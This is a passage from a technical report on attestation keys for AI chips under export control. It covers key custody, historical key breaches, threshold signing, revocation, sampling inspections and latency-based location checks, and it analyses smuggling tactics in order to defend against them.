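Another argument for shared secrets is that the hardware is cheap. A chip needs only a small hash circuit to calculate HMAC(K, nonce), while signatures take more silicon and more time. HMAC with a long key should also withstand quantum computers, which would break elliptic-curve signatures. But someone has to hold K to check the answer, so public keys can't replace the central store of secrets. These advantages might justify shared secrets for a cable or a power supply, but they hardly apply to an AI chip that sells for tens of thousands of dollars and can already sign. In August 2024, the US standards agency NIST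 also approved signature methods designed to resist quantum computers.

A store could also provide continuity if the maker fails or loses interest. Customers of Intel's first attestation service had to move to something else when it closed in 2025. If a maker had deposited its chips' secrets with a trustee, a successor could take over their certification, though it could also do this with just a list of public keys and an issuing key of its own. Scarlata, Johnson and colleagues, all at Intel, describe how third parties can build their own attestation infrastructure with ordinary public-key methods such as ECDSA. A successor couldn't repair the chips' firmware without the firmware-signing key, so a trustee would do more good by holding that key than by holding the device keys.

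The last argument for central storage is accountability. Copies of secrets may be scattered among suppliers and contractors whom nobody has listed, so a government might reasonably prefer a single custodian with guards, logs, an inspector and a named official who answers for mistakes. The custodian could also withdraw recognition from a diverted chip at once. However, it only needs to control which public keys count to do that, and a registry lets it do so without storing device keys. A registry also makes the custodian easier to hold to account, because outsiders can keep old copies and see what changed. If an official misuses a stored device key, the registry doesn't change and the signature looks genuine.

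For AI chips that sign, the advantage of central key storage over public keys is the flexibility to handle unforeseen changes. The maker has to weigh that advantage against the harm a key theft would cause.

### One theft, a million identities

In an example with invented numbers, a store holds the secrets of one million chips, and thieves have a 1 percent chance each year of copying it. The expected loss is 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000 forgeable identities a year. Without the store, thieves have to open chips one at a time in a laboratory. If they manage 50 a year, the loss is 50 identities.

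The store's custodian would have to cut the chance of theft to 0.005 percent a year, or one theft in 20,000 years, to bring its expected loss down to 50. The store also doesn't stop people from opening chips, so its expected loss of 10,000 is added to the 50 from that.

The average loss combines many years in which nothing happens with a rare year in which every chip becomes doubtful at once. If the chance of such a year is 1 percent, the chance of at least one within ten years is about 9.6 percent.

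Central storage compares even worse with on-chip keys if extracting a key ruins the chip. A smuggler wants a dummy server to answer challenges while the real chips go abroad. If he has to destroy each chip to get its key, he can satisfy the inspector but has no chips left to sell. If he gets the keys from a central store, he can satisfy the inspector and still sell the chips.

An employee who can read the key store can sign as any chip whose key it holds, without having to break in. An access log may record that the employee opened a file, but it can't record how they used a copy outside the system.

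Governments can also compel a custodian to hand over its keys or use them. In 2013 a US court ordered Lavabit, a small email company, to hand over the private key that protected the connections of all its roughly 400,000 users, because the FBI wanted data about one of them. Lavabit's owner eventually complied and closed the service. In 2016 another US court ordered Apple to write and sign special software to help the FBI get into one iPhone. Apple resisted, and the FBI dropped the case after it found another way in, so no appeal court settled the question. A chip maker that has no device keys can't hand them over, but it will always have a key for signing software, and a court could order it to use that key, as one ordered Apple to.

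Finally, a central key store weakens the evidence from every chip whose key it holds, even if nobody steals or misuses a key, because the operator of a diverted chip can claim that the custodian made the signature.

### The SecurID breach

In 2011 RSA, a security company, suffered a theft similar to the one in the illustration. Its SecurID token was a small device that showed a new code every 30 or 60 seconds, which employees entered with a password to log in at work. According to Boston University's *The March 2011 RSA Hack*, the factory put a random 128-bit seed into each token, and the code was a hash of the seed, the time and the serial number. A server with the same seed calculated the code it expected. This was in effect shared-secret attestation with a clock in place of the nonce. According to SiliconANGLE (2011), 30,000 organisations used about 40 million tokens.

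On 17 March 2011, RSA announced that intruders had extracted information from its systems, some of it about SecurID. In its *Open Letter*, RSA said it was confident that the information did not allow a successful direct attack on any SecurID customer, though attackers could use it to weaken the system as part of a broader attack. RSA later told Congress that it had contacted thousands of customers to help them take precautions.

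On 2 June, RSA confirmed that someone had used the stolen information in an attempted attack on Lockheed Martin, a large US defence contractor, as ITPro's *RSA offers token replacement after Lockheed attacks* (2011) reports. RSA then wrote a letter offering new tokens only to certain customers, and it still maintained that the attack did not reflect a new weakness in SecurID, according to IEEE Spectrum's *RSA Tries to Quell Customer Anger by Offering New Security Tokens*. But RSA's chairman told the Wall Street Journal that the company was ready to replace tokens for "virtually every customer we have", according to *RSA Security offers to replace SecurID tokens* (2011).

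The breach cost RSA's parent company, EMC, $66.3 million between April and June, not counting the work of securing its own systems. At the end of June, EMC had another $81.3 million in reserve to help customers, as Computerworld (2011) reported from EMC's accounts.

For years, people disputed what the intruders took. RSA still hadn't said when it offered the new tokens, and many security experts suspected that the intruders had taken the seeds, according to Channel Insider's *RSA to Reissue SecurID Tokens*. In 2021, Wired published accounts from former RSA staff who said that the seeds had been stolen.

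SecurID closely resembles attestation with shared secrets, but it resembles attestation with signatures only if somebody stores the device keys. The customers' servers needed the seeds to check codes. RSA didn't need to keep copies after delivering the seeds, except perhaps to help customers who lost theirs.

A theft of chip secrets would be worse than the theft of RSA's token seeds in two ways. First, an attestation needs no password, whereas a thief with a seed still needed the user's password and had to find out whose token it was. Those obstacles may be why RSA felt able to rule out a direct attack. Second, a secret in a chip's fuses lasts as long as the chip, whereas a company can post its employees new tokens.

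### The reported theft of SIM keys

A SIM card also contains a shared secret, usually called Ki, and the phone company has a copy. The network sends the card a random number, and the card uses Ki to calculate a reply and a key for encrypting the call. SIM card makers write Ki into each card and send the phone companies files of the same keys, so for a while they have the keys of millions of customers.

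In February 2015, The Intercept reported that British and American spies had stolen such keys from Gemalto, which made about two billion SIM cards a year. The report relied on documents from 2010 that Edward Snowden had leaked. The spies looked for key files being sent between SIM makers and phone companies, partly by reading employees' email. In one document, the British agency GCHQ claimed to have got into Gemalto's entire network. Another document mentioned 300,000 keys for a phone company in Somalia.

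Gemalto investigated for less than a week. It concluded that the agencies had probably attacked it in 2010 and 2011, but had reached only its office networks and could not have stolen SIM keys on a massive scale. It said that by 2010 it used a secure system to send keys to most customers, and that it had never sold SIM cards to the Somali company. It also said that stolen keys would expose only calls on older 2G networks. Outside experts doubted this, and doubted that anyone could rule out a theft by a spy agency so quickly. Nobody has published a reliable count of the stolen keys.

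As with SecurID, how closely this case resembles signature-based attestation depends on whether secrets leave the chip. The case also adds the risk of theft during delivery. A seed list sent from a chip supplier to a device maker is much like a file of SIM keys sent to a phone company, and a thief can take it without breaking into either company's vault. The alleged thieves were also states, which are far more patient than smugglers, so an overseer who guards only against criminals would be preparing for the easier opponent.

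### Clipper's two escrow agents

On 16 April 1993 the White House announced Clipper, a chip that would encrypt telephone calls but let officials with legal authority listen in. The National Security Agency had designed it. Each chip had its own 80-bit key, and the government kept a copy in two parts, one with the standards agency NIST and the other with a division of the Treasury Department.

Neither agent could learn anything about the key from its part alone. For example, if the 4-bit key is 1011, the first agent's part could be the random number 0110. The second agent's part would then be 1101, which has a 1 wherever the key and the random number differ. The first agent knows only 0110, which fits every possible key equally well. Writing a 1 wherever the two parts differ gives back 1011.

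The chip encrypted each call's key with its own key and sent the result along with the call. To listen, investigators would present their legal authority to both agents, collect the two parts of the chip's key and combine them.

After that, the investigators' equipment had the whole key. Unless it deleted the key as required, it could decrypt any call the chip ever made, not only those the court order covered. Critics also objected that both agents belonged to the executive branch, and that the encryption method was secret, so outsiders couldn't check it. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze showed that users could get around the escrow. Only a 16-bit checksum protected the data investigators needed, so a user could try random values until one passed, which took less than an hour on average. The chip had few buyers outside the government, which eventually abandoned it.

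CNAS mentions Clipper as an example of how not to build a government mechanism into hardware. Clipper's purpose is a poor match for attestation, because its designers wanted to decrypt calls, which requires a secret and can't be done with public keys alone. A central store of attestation keys would let its custodians impersonate chips, but not decrypt conversations. The way Clipper split keys is more relevant, because an authority could split an issuing key the same way and would face the same objections about who holds the parts and what happens once someone combines them.

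### Hardware security modules and key ceremonies

Issuing keys and firmware-signing keys have to exist outside the chips, so their owners need to guard them. Owners normally start with a hardware security module (HSM), which generates a key internally and signs the hashes that staff send it. A good HSM erases its keys if it detects someone opening it or drilling into it.

An HSM makes a key hard to copy, but someone who takes over the computer connected to it can still misuse the key by requesting a certificate for an invented chip, because the HSM can't check whether the chip exists. The owner can require several employees to insert smart cards for each signature, but nobody can do that for every chip on an assembly line. A more practical rule would let three employees approve a quota, say 10,000 certificates for one shift, after which the HSM stops until they approve another. An auditor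 could then compare the HSM's count of certificates signed with the number of chips that left the line.

The owner also needs a backup of the key in case the HSM breaks. For custody purposes, another HSM with the same key counts as a copy, as does an encrypted file together with the means to decrypt it. An auditor should ask about these copies too.

Key ceremonies address the separate risk that someone copied the key on the day it was created. Several people follow a written script in a secure room while others watch and cameras record. They check the equipment's seals and the hash of its software, have the HSM generate the key, and read out the hash of the public key so that every witness can write it down. They then make the backups and hand out the smart cards, which go into numbered, tamper-evident bags.

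ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the internet's domain names, has held such ceremonies since 2010 for the key at the top of the system that protects those names from forgery. It normally holds four a year and streams them online. Unlocking the HSM requires at least three of the seven outside volunteers assigned to that site to be present. In February 2020 ICANN had to postpone a ceremony because the lock on a safe had jammed, so the schedule for using even an offline key needs to allow for delays.

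A chip maker could do the same for its root key and invite an export agency to watch. The agency's witness would have good evidence that nobody made an extra copy that day. She would still have to trust the company that built the HSM, since she can't see inside it. She would also need to return for later ceremonies, or at least check the bags and the count of signatures, because watching the first ceremony gives her no evidence about what happens afterward.

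### Threshold signing

Under Clipper, investigators had to reassemble the key to use it. Threshold signing avoids this because the custodians produce a signature together while each keeps its part of the key secret.

Suppose the private key 7 from the earlier example with powers of 2 is an issuing key, and any two of three custodians should be able to sign. Their parts come from the line 7 + 6x, which equals the key at x = 0. At x = 1, 2 and 3, the line gives the custodians 2, 8 and 3, modulo 11. Two points determine a line, so any two custodians could combine their parts to find the key. A single custodian can't narrow it down at all, because for every possible key there is a line through her point that equals that key at x = 0.

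Custodians 1 and 2 sign like this:

1. Custodian 1 doubles her part to get 4. Custodian 2 takes minus his part, and −8 is 3 modulo 11. These values add up to 7, but the two custodians don't show them to each other.
2. They pick the secret random numbers 2 and 3, and publish 2^2 = 4 and 2^3 = 8. The product is 32, or 9 modulo 23.
3. The challenge is 3. Custodian 1 answers 2 + 3 × 4 = 14, which is 3 modulo 11. Custodian 2 answers 3 + 3 × 3 = 12, which is 1.
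4. Adding the answers gives 4.

The opening number 9, the challenge 3 and the answer 4 are the same as when a single signer had the whole key. A verifier checks them with the same public key, 13, and can't tell how many people signed. The custodians can also create the parts of the key jointly, so the whole key never exists in one place.

Real protocols add steps to stop a dishonest custodian from choosing his random number after seeing the others'. The Internet Research Task Force published one such protocol, FROST, for Schnorr signatures in 2024. ECDSA, which Nvidia uses for its certificates, is harder to split among custodians because its formula divides by the one-time number k, which no custodian may know. Protocols for splitting it exist, but they require more work from the custodians.

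A second illustration, again with invented numbers, shows how much this can help. Five custodians each hold a part of an issuing key, and any three can sign. Each has a 2 percent chance a year of falling to a thief, independently of the others. The thief needs at least three:

- exactly three: 10 × 0.02³ × 0.98² = 0.0077 percent
- exactly four: 5 × 0.02⁴ × 0.98 = 0.00008 percent
- all five: 0.02⁵, which is too small to matter

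The total is about 0.008 percent, compared with 2 percent for one custodian who holds the whole key. The custodians can also still sign after two of them lose their parts in accidents such as fires.

The calculation assumes that the thief has to steal all three parts in the same year. If the parts never change, he can steal one this year and wait for the others. Over ten years, each custodian has an 18 percent chance of losing a part to theft, and the chance that at least three do rises to about 4.6 percent. Custodians can prevent this by periodically replacing their parts with new ones for the same key, for instance every year, and destroying the old ones. The public key stays the same, so nobody has to issue new certificates. With yearly replacement, the ten-year chance is about 0.08 percent.

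Independence is harder to arrange. Suppose all five custodians use the same model of HSM, and there is a 0.5 percent chance a year that someone finds a flaw that opens them all. The total chance of losing the key is then about 0.51 percent, about 65 times the earlier figure, and adding more custodians with the same HSM wouldn't reduce it much. Sharing software, a cloud provider or a maintenance contractor has a similar effect.

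A shared government is the hardest of these to avoid. Five companies in one country may have different HSMs, buildings and staff, but a single law or a few court orders can compel at least three of them. Clipper's two escrow agents had separate offices but answered to the same president. Five domestic custodians may protect well against a thief, but protecting against the government itself requires that it be unable to compel at least three of the five.

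## When a key leaks: detection, revocation and replacement

Researchers have extracted attestation keys from commercial processors, SC Media reports, but the makers don't necessarily consider this their problem to fix. Intel repeats in *TEE.fail* (2025) that it considers such physical attacks out of scope. AMD takes the same view of a different attack that needs physical access in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, although it released a fix in December 2025. An export agency has to plan for the attacks these notices exclude, because the operator has physical access to the chips.

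### Signs that a key has leaked

Copying a key doesn't change it, so an agency has to look for signs that someone is using the copy. If an official challenges two data centres at once and both return valid answers from one device key, at least one answer came from a copy or a relay. Two answers from one key that arrive a second apart and report different firmware are just as suspicious, because a chip can't switch firmware that fast. A chip could also include in each signed report a counter that rises by one every time, as many security keys for website logins do. Someone signing with a copy of the key would sooner or later reuse a number the real chip had already used.

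These tests work only if both devices holding the key answer. A smuggler who leaves a dummy server with the stolen key in Malaysia and runs the real chip in China has no reason to let the real chip answer, so the official would never see a duplicate. She would have to inspect the dummy server in person to catch him.

Comparing the number of chips verifiers have seen with the number the factory made is also a weak test. Suppose a maker has certified one million chips, and 600,000 of them have ever answered a challenge. A thief with an issuing key could add up to 400,000 invented chips before the count exceeded one million. Checking each public key against the factory's records would expose the first invented chip.

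### DigiNotar and public certificate logs

In the summer of 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority for websites, and issued more than 500 false certificates, including one for Google's sites. DigiNotar noticed the intrusion in July, revoked the false certificates it could find and didn't tell the public. It missed the Google certificate, which someone used to intercept connections from about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran. In late August a Gmail user there reported a warning from his browser, Chrome, which had a built-in list of the keys that Google's sites were allowed to use. Browser makers then stopped trusting DigiNotar altogether, and it was bankrupt within a month.

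Google had no way to see that DigiNotar had issued a certificate in its name. Google engineers responded with Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that anyone can search for unauthorized certificates. Since 2018, Chrome has rejected new website certificates that don't come with proof that they were submitted to such logs.

To make deletions detectable, the log's operator hashes each certificate, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash is left. For four certificates with hashes A, B, C and D, the operator computes P = hash(A, B) and Q = hash(C, D), then R = hash(P, Q), and signs R. To prove that the third certificate is in the log, the operator supplies D and P. Anyone can compute Q from C and D, then R from P and Q, and compare the result with the signed R. Removing a certificate would change R. For a log of a million certificates, a proof takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.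 The operator could still show different logs to different people, so auditors should compare the values of R they receive.

A chip maker could log its device certificates the same way. If verifiers accepted only logged certificates, a thief with a factory's issuing key would have to publicly log the certificates for any chips he invented, and the maker could check the log against each day's production. The maker might object that a log would reveal its output to competitors. A log also wouldn't expose a stolen device key, because the certificate for that key is genuine.

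### Enclosures that show tampering

An enclosure around the chip can reveal an attempt to extract the key. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, distinguish two kinds. A tamper-evident enclosure shows a later inspector that someone opened it. A tamper-responsive enclosure detects the intrusion itself, for example from a change in the electrical resistance of a wire mesh in its walls, and erases the keys or destroys the chip. It probably needs a battery, because an attacker would start by unplugging the hardware.

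Erasing the key also leaves the chip unable to report the attack. Petrie and Aarne therefore suggest that each accelerator frequently send an "all OK" signal, so that inspectors can investigate any that stops sending it. For oversight, the signal would have to include a signature and a fresh nonce, or the operator could replay an old signal.

AI chips are hard to enclose. A B200, one of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so air or liquid has to pass through or touch the enclosure. An enclosure around a whole rack is quicker to design, but it holds more parts that might need repair, and each repair requires opening it. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat even the best current enclosures, though the cost per device is hard to estimate.

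They consider tamper evidence sufficient for verification, as long as no one can tamper with many devices undetected. Ansari also argues for tamper evidence over tamper-proofing, by analogy with nuclear inspections. That seems right for an agency that can send inspectors, but a broken seal has no effect until an inspector sees it.

### How many chips to inspect

An agency can't examine every chip, but checking a random sample is surprisingly effective. Suppose an operator declares 10,000 chips, of which 100 are absent or false. An official picks 300 at random from the list and challenges them in person.

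Each false chip has a 97 percent chance of being left out of the sample, so the chance that all 100 are left out is about 0.97^100, or 4.8 percent. (The exact figure is 4.7 percent, because the draws aren't quite independent.) The sample therefore has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one false chip. The size of the inventory hardly matters. If 1 percent of a million chips were false, a sample of 300 would work about as well.

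Detection is harder when fewer chips are false. If the operator has diverted only 10 chips, the same sample has a 26 percent chance of including a false one, and raising that chance back to 95 percent would require testing about 2,600 chips.

The calculation also makes several assumptions that an operator could try to break:

- **The official picks individual chips.** It's tempting to pick whole racks instead. With 72 chips to a rack, 10,000 chips fill about 139 racks. If she tests every chip in five racks and the operator has put all his false chips in two, her chance of finding any is 7 percent, although she has tested about 360 chips.
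- **Nobody moves chips after the draw.** If the operator learns the selection a day early, he can borrow real chips for those positions.
- **The test always exposes a false chip.** A dummy with a stolen key returns a valid signature even with every cable to the outside unplugged. She should therefore also give each chip a computation that cheaper hardware couldn't finish in time. If her test exposes only half of the false chips, the probability falls from 95 to 78 percent.
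- **A missing chip counts as missing.** The operator may say that it's away for repair, and she then has to trace it.
- **The list is complete.** A sample from the declared chips can't find undeclared ones.

Chips can also fail verification when nobody has cheated. Nvidia's Hopper GPUs can permanently switch off a faulty memory channel, which changes the chip's measurements. According to Nvidia, drivers older than a certain version don't account for this change and report a mismatch. If 1 percent of chips failed for reasons like this, a sample of 300 would produce about three false alarms at a site with no cheating. The official needs a second test for chips that fail, such as a retry with a newer driver while she keeps the chip in sight.

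### What to revoke

Once the agency knows or suspects that a key has leaked, it wants verifiers to stop accepting the key without rejecting too many legitimate chips. Suppose a maker has produced one million chips and used each of its four factory keys to certify 250,000 of them.

| Leaked secret | Certificates to revoke | Fraud that this stops | Honest chips lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One device key | That chip's | Impersonation of one chip | One at most |
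| A list of seeds for one batch | 10,000 chips' | Impersonation of any chip in the batch | Up to 10,000 |
| A factory's issuing key | The factory's | Any number of invented chips | Up to 250,000 |
| The root key | The root | Invented chips and invented factories | All one million, plus other products under the same root |

Revoking a stolen issuing key also shuts out many legitimate chips, because a verifier can't distinguish their certificates from the thief's. Dates in the certificates don't help, since the thief can write any date. But if the agency has a trusted record from before the theft, such as its own list of licensed public keys or a log with reliable dates, it can keep accepting the chips on that record and reject the rest.

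Makers can limit the damage from a leak by using each factory key to certify fewer devices. Nvidia's *NDIS Platform Root Certificate* page lists numbered certificates for its switch trays, so Nvidia should be able to revoke number 01 without affecting trays certified under number 02.

No higher authority can revoke a root key, so every verifier has to remove the root from its own software. Even a planned change takes months. Google created a new root for Android attestation in July 2025 and asked app developers to add it by January 2026. Phones that fetch their certificates online have used only the new root since 10 April 2026, according to Bayton's *What is the key attestation root certificate change in 2026?*. Older phones with factory keys can't switch and still depend on the old root. Google also advises verifiers not to download their trusted roots automatically, because whoever controlled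 the download could then choose which roots the verifiers trust.

Revoking a certificate also raises doubts about answers the chip has already given. If a key leaked in March and the maker revoked it in June, an answer from April may be false. The revocation notice should therefore include the earliest date the key might have leaked.

### The gap before a verifier finds out

A verifier can check certificates for revocation one at a time, as Nvidia's OCSP service allows, or download a list of all revoked certificates, which works offline but goes out of date.

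An OCSP service can reply "good" for any certificate that hasn't been revoked, even one the authority never issued. DigiNotar's service originally worked this way, so it would have returned "good" for a false certificate until someone found it. In September 2011 the company switched to approving only certificates it recognised. An auditor should ask a chip maker whether its service returns "good" for every unrevoked certificate or only for those it recognises.

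A stolen key remains usable until the maker discovers the leak and revokes the certificate, and the auditor downloads the new revocation list. Suppose a key leaks on 1 March and the maker finds out on the 20th. The maker takes four days to confirm the leak and revoke the certificate, and the auditor downloads a new list every Sunday. The thief then has up to a month to use the key, and most of that time passes before the maker knows about the leak. Daily downloads would shorten the delay by less than a week.

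Sometimes the status service doesn't answer. If the verifier accepts the chip anyway, an operator can evade the revocation check by blocking the query on his own network. If it rejects the chip, every honest data centre will fail verification whenever the maker's server breaks down.

In *Store certificate revocation status locally*, the Android developer Chan proposes a compromise for phones that check another device's attestation while offline. The check passes if the phone has found every certificate in the chain unrevoked within the past 30 days, or if the certificates are new enough (at most 32 days old for all of them, or 32 for the last one and 72 for the others). Under the first rule, a phone may accept a revoked key for up to 30 days. The second limits how long a stolen device key is useful, but it doesn't stop someone with an issuing key, who can create new certificates with recent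 dates.

An inspector doesn't have to decide on the spot whether a GPU's key is good, unlike most verifiers, such as a customer about to send the GPU secret data. The inspector can save the nonce and the signed report, mark the check as unfinished, and query the certificate's status from her own office that evening. She should set a deadline, perhaps a week, after which an unfinished check counts as a failure. She can also check saved reports against later revocation lists to find keys that had already leaked when she visited.

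### Android's leaked attestation keys

Google has more public experience with revoking attestation keys than any AI chip maker. Before phones received keys online, manufacturers installed the same key in many phones so that apps couldn't use it to track an individual phone. Android's compatibility rules suggest sharing a key among up to 100,000 phones of a model.

Some manufacturers failed to protect these keys. A-SIT Plus' *Leaked Keyboxes* explains that the keys often came in files called keyboxes, which were supposed to be encrypted for one particular phone. Some factories used unencrypted files meant for testing, and anyone who extracted one could install it on another device. A market in working keyboxes followed, mostly for people who had modified their phones and wanted apps to accept them.

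Google looks for leaked keys in attestation data and on social media, and researchers also report keys to it. Heavy use makes a leaked key easier to detect, so careful users limit how often they use it. Community reports suggest that traded keys typically last from a few days to two weeks before revocation. Some sellers advertise premium keys that supposedly last for months or years, but A-SIT Plus advises scepticism about these. A key that a smuggler used only once a year, for an inspection, would be much harder to notice.

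Google found both OCSP and standard revocation lists too inflexible. *Trust but verify attestation with revocation* (Barnes and Willden, 2019) announced a single web file to replace them. The file lists each problem key as "revoked" (permanent) or "suspended" (temporary) and gives a reason, such as a leaked key or a software flaw. A secure web connection protects the file in transit, but unless the file is also signed, an auditor who saves a copy can't later prove what Google published that day.

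According to Android Developers' *Verify hardware-backed key pairs with key attestation*, Google usually revokes a leaked key within several days of discovering the leak. Google may take longer if revocation would affect many phones, or if it can first give those phones new keys. So the most widely shared keys, which are the most useful to steal, may stay valid the longest. Phones that launch with Android 16 use only online provisioning, which lets Google revoke a single phone's key.

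Each Nvidia GPU already has its own key, so a single leaked device key doesn't create this dilemma for Nvidia, but a theft from a factory would.

### Who may revoke

A chip keeps running after revocation, but its owner can lose a great deal if customers or an export licence depend on attestation. Nvidia recommends that a user whose GPU certificate chain has been revoked stop using the device or software and get a replacement. An owner who has done nothing wrong may therefore have to spend tens of thousands of dollars on a replacement GPU.

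Whoever can revoke certificates can put pressure on chip owners. A maker might revoke old chips to sell new ones, and a government might revoke a rival's chips in a trade dispute. An operator could also abuse revocation by selling a chip abroad, reporting its key as stolen, and asking for the chip to be removed from the inventory. Such a request should therefore lead to a site visit.

Google's two categories suggest a reasonable division of powers. Either the maker or the agency could suspend a chip alone for, say, two weeks, because a leaked key must be dealt with quickly. Permanent revocation would require the agreement of both, a published reason, and a chance for the owner to have the chip examined. An agency that runs its own verifier can also overrule the maker. It can reject chips on its own blocklist, which A-SIT Plus' Android verifier supports, and keep accepting a chip under its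 own certificate after the maker has withdrawn recognition.

### New keys for chips already in use

If flawed firmware exposed a key, the maker can fix the firmware and give the chip a new key. Intel does this for its server processors and publishes new reference data with each fix. For fixes to its server processors, AMD's May 2026 security bulletin has a column for the version values to expect in attestations.

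Verifiers may not apply the new standard at once. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* gives 10 February 2026 as the disclosure date for its latest round of fixes. Verifiers that request "early" data got the new standard that day, but those on the default setting will get it on 10 February 2027. Until then, verifiers on the default setting can accept an unpatched machine as up to date. The extra year helps data centres that need time to patch, but an export agency should choose the early data and set its own deadline.

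A fix doesn't help if the thief has the secret from which the chip derives all its keys. On a Caliptra chip, the owner can recover by burning fresh field entropy into spare fuses to get a new LDevID key. An agency that fills all the fuses before shipment, to stop the operator from changing the key, gives up this option. It could instead fill half the fuses and keep the rest for an emergency. The operator could then burn the remaining fuses himself, but this would mainly hurt him, because his chip would stop matching the agency's records. If the operator extracted the secret, he can presumably extract the new entropy too, so the agency should replace his chip instead.

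Changing a chip's key "deactivates" the old certificate, as the Open Compute Project puts it, but doesn't revoke it. A thief who copied the old key before the update can still sign with it, and verifiers will accept those signatures until someone revokes the certificate. Deactivation is enough for a routine update, provided the chip refuses to go back to the old firmware, but after a leak the agency also needs to revoke the certificate.

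### Quantum-resistant signatures

A large quantum computer could compute elliptic-curve private keys from public ones, so a registry of a million public keys, harmless today, would become as dangerous as a database of private keys. Old signed reports would also lose their value as evidence unless someone could prove that they predated the computer.

ML-DSA, the main quantum-resistant signature method that NIST approved in 2024, has large keys and signatures. At its highest security level, a public key and a signature together take 7,219 bytes, compared with 192 for the 384-bit elliptic-curve keys that Nvidia uses. The keys and signatures in a chain of five certificates therefore take about 36 kilobytes instead of 1, which matters for a security processor with little memory.

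Support for quantum-resistant device keys in AI chips is uneven, and makers have published little about which chips on sale have them. The H100's device key is an elliptic-curve key, which is not quantum-resistant. Version 2.0 of Caliptra can derive a quantum-resistant (ML-DSA) identity key alongside the elliptic-curve key, so chips that adopt it could have both from the start. Version 1.4 of SPDM, the protocol that Nvidia's GPUs use for attestation, added quantum-resistant signatures in 2025. Google's new Android root is still an elliptic-curve key, but an ML-DSA root is planned.

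Some chips have their first signature method built into the circuit. Ansari relays a warning from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, that such hardware needs replacing if the method becomes obsolete. A partial remedy is possible if firmware can add the new method:

1. The maker releases firmware that can make ML-DSA signatures.
2. The chip derives an ML-DSA key from the secret that its earlier start-up stage passes on. The derivation uses a hash function, and quantum computers are much less of a threat to those.
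3. The chip signs the new public key and the agency's nonce with its old key.
4. The agency records the new public key and, from an announced date, accepts only that one.

The agency has to finish step 4 while the old signatures are still trustworthy. Once they aren't, anyone with a quantum computer could forge the old key's approval and enrol their own key.

The start-up check on firmware may remain weak even after the key is replaced. Nvidia signs its firmware with RSA, which a quantum computer would also break, so an attacker could forge Nvidia's signature on malicious firmware. If the new key depends on a hash of the firmware, as in a DICE chip, the malicious version would get a different key and fail attestation. Otherwise, the agency would have to replace the chip.

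Normal chip turnover may leave enough time to replace elliptic-curve signatures. A draft NIST timetable from 2024 would end their use after 2035, and most AI chips bought in 2026 will probably be obsolete by then. Root keys last longer. The certificate for Google's new root key, for example, runs until July 2035. An agency could ask the makers of chips it licenses now whether firmware can add a new signature method, and could enrol the new keys as soon as they exist.

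## Attestation in export control: locations, inventories and licences

The export official now has chips with certified keys, a verifier that the operator doesn't control, and a plan for leaks. She wants to know whether the licensed chips are still where the licence says they are. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, has studied several ways to find out. Its *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* separates this question from who has access to an exported chip and what they use it for. Attestation helps less with those two questions.

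An export-control official could time a chip's signed response to calculate the farthest away it could be, or require the operator to run software that regularly reports an inventory. She could also allow exports only of chips that stop working unless her agency keeps approving them. The agency, rather than the chip, would then hold the private key that matters.

### Timing the answer

A dummy server in Malaysia needs time to relay a verifier's nonce to a real chip in China, because light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. Suppose a landmark server, a trusted computer at a known place, sends a nonce and gets the signed answer 10 milliseconds later. The signal had an average of 5 milliseconds to travel each way, so the device that signed the nonce is within 1,000 km of the landmark. Each extra millisecond in the round trip adds 100 km to that limit.

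Suppose the landmark is in Singapore and the licensed data centre is just across the border in Malaysia. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km away, so an answer from there takes almost 20 milliseconds even over a perfectly straight cable. An answer within 10 milliseconds therefore rules out Hainan and mainland China. The operator can delay an answer, but that only makes the chip look as if it could be further away.

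AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that GPS is poorly suited to verifying a chip's location because it is too easy to spoof and its signals often can't get through the walls of a data centre.

A determined smuggler could use a chain of microwave links to answer from farther away than the fibre assumption allows, because radio waves travel through air at almost 300 km per millisecond. To cover any technology, the official should count 150 km for each millisecond of the round trip. A 10-millisecond answer then places the chip within 1,500 km, which still excludes Hainan.

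Much of the measured time comes from cable detours, busy routers and the chip's signing, rather than from distance. If the answer takes 42 milliseconds, the limit at fibre speed is 4,200 km, which includes much of China. If the official knows that this model of chip takes at least 30 milliseconds to sign, she can subtract 30 and get 1,200 km. She must subtract the shortest possible signing time, not the average. If she subtracted an average of 35, she would get 700 km, although a chip that happened to sign quickly could be 1,200 km away. Random delays only add time, so if she repeats the test a hundred times, the fastest answer gives the tightest limit.

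The chip could also do most of the computation before the nonce arrives. In a Schnorr exchange, only one multiplication and one addition depend on the challenge. With ECDSA, the chip could pick the one-time number k and compute r in advance, leaving only a hash and some simple arithmetic. The firmware would have to support this, and the chip would have to protect the stored values of k as carefully as its private key.

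### Who can deceive a landmark

The device key stays in the chip, and the landmark needs only the public key and an accurate clock. It should also have its own signing key, to sign a record of when it sent the nonce and when it received the answer. Someone who controls the landmark can't forge the chip's signature, but he can change the recorded round-trip time, for example from 42 milliseconds to 4. The official would therefore want to use landmarks run by different organisations, or run her own.

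In December 2025, TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reported that Nvidia had privately demonstrated software that estimates a chip's location from communication delays with servers that Nvidia runs. Nvidia would therefore both certify the chip's key and measure the delays used to locate the chip.

The landmark locates the private key. If a smuggler has extracted the key and put it in a dummy server in Malaysia, the dummy answers promptly and the chip can be anywhere. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, try to solve this by identifying a GPU from its hardware characteristics instead of a key. Their proof of concept recognised GPUs with up to 100 percent accuracy in small-scale tests. Such tests can't show how often two chips would look alike in a population of a million, or whether a smuggler could build something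 that imitates a known chip.

A chip can't respond to an attestation request while it is switched off in a crate. Erich Grunewald of IAPS told Transformer (*Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*) that smuggling usually involves a shell company or distributor that imports the GPUs legally into a third country, relabels them and ships them to China. Those chips may never be switched on in the country named on the licence. The official therefore needs to set a deadline for each chip's first response, perhaps 60 days after delivery, and have someone investigate if the chip misses it.

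A chip can also stay in Malaysia while a customer in China uses it remotely, and a location check would find nothing wrong. Some Chinese companies rent computing power from foreign data centres instead of buying chips, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

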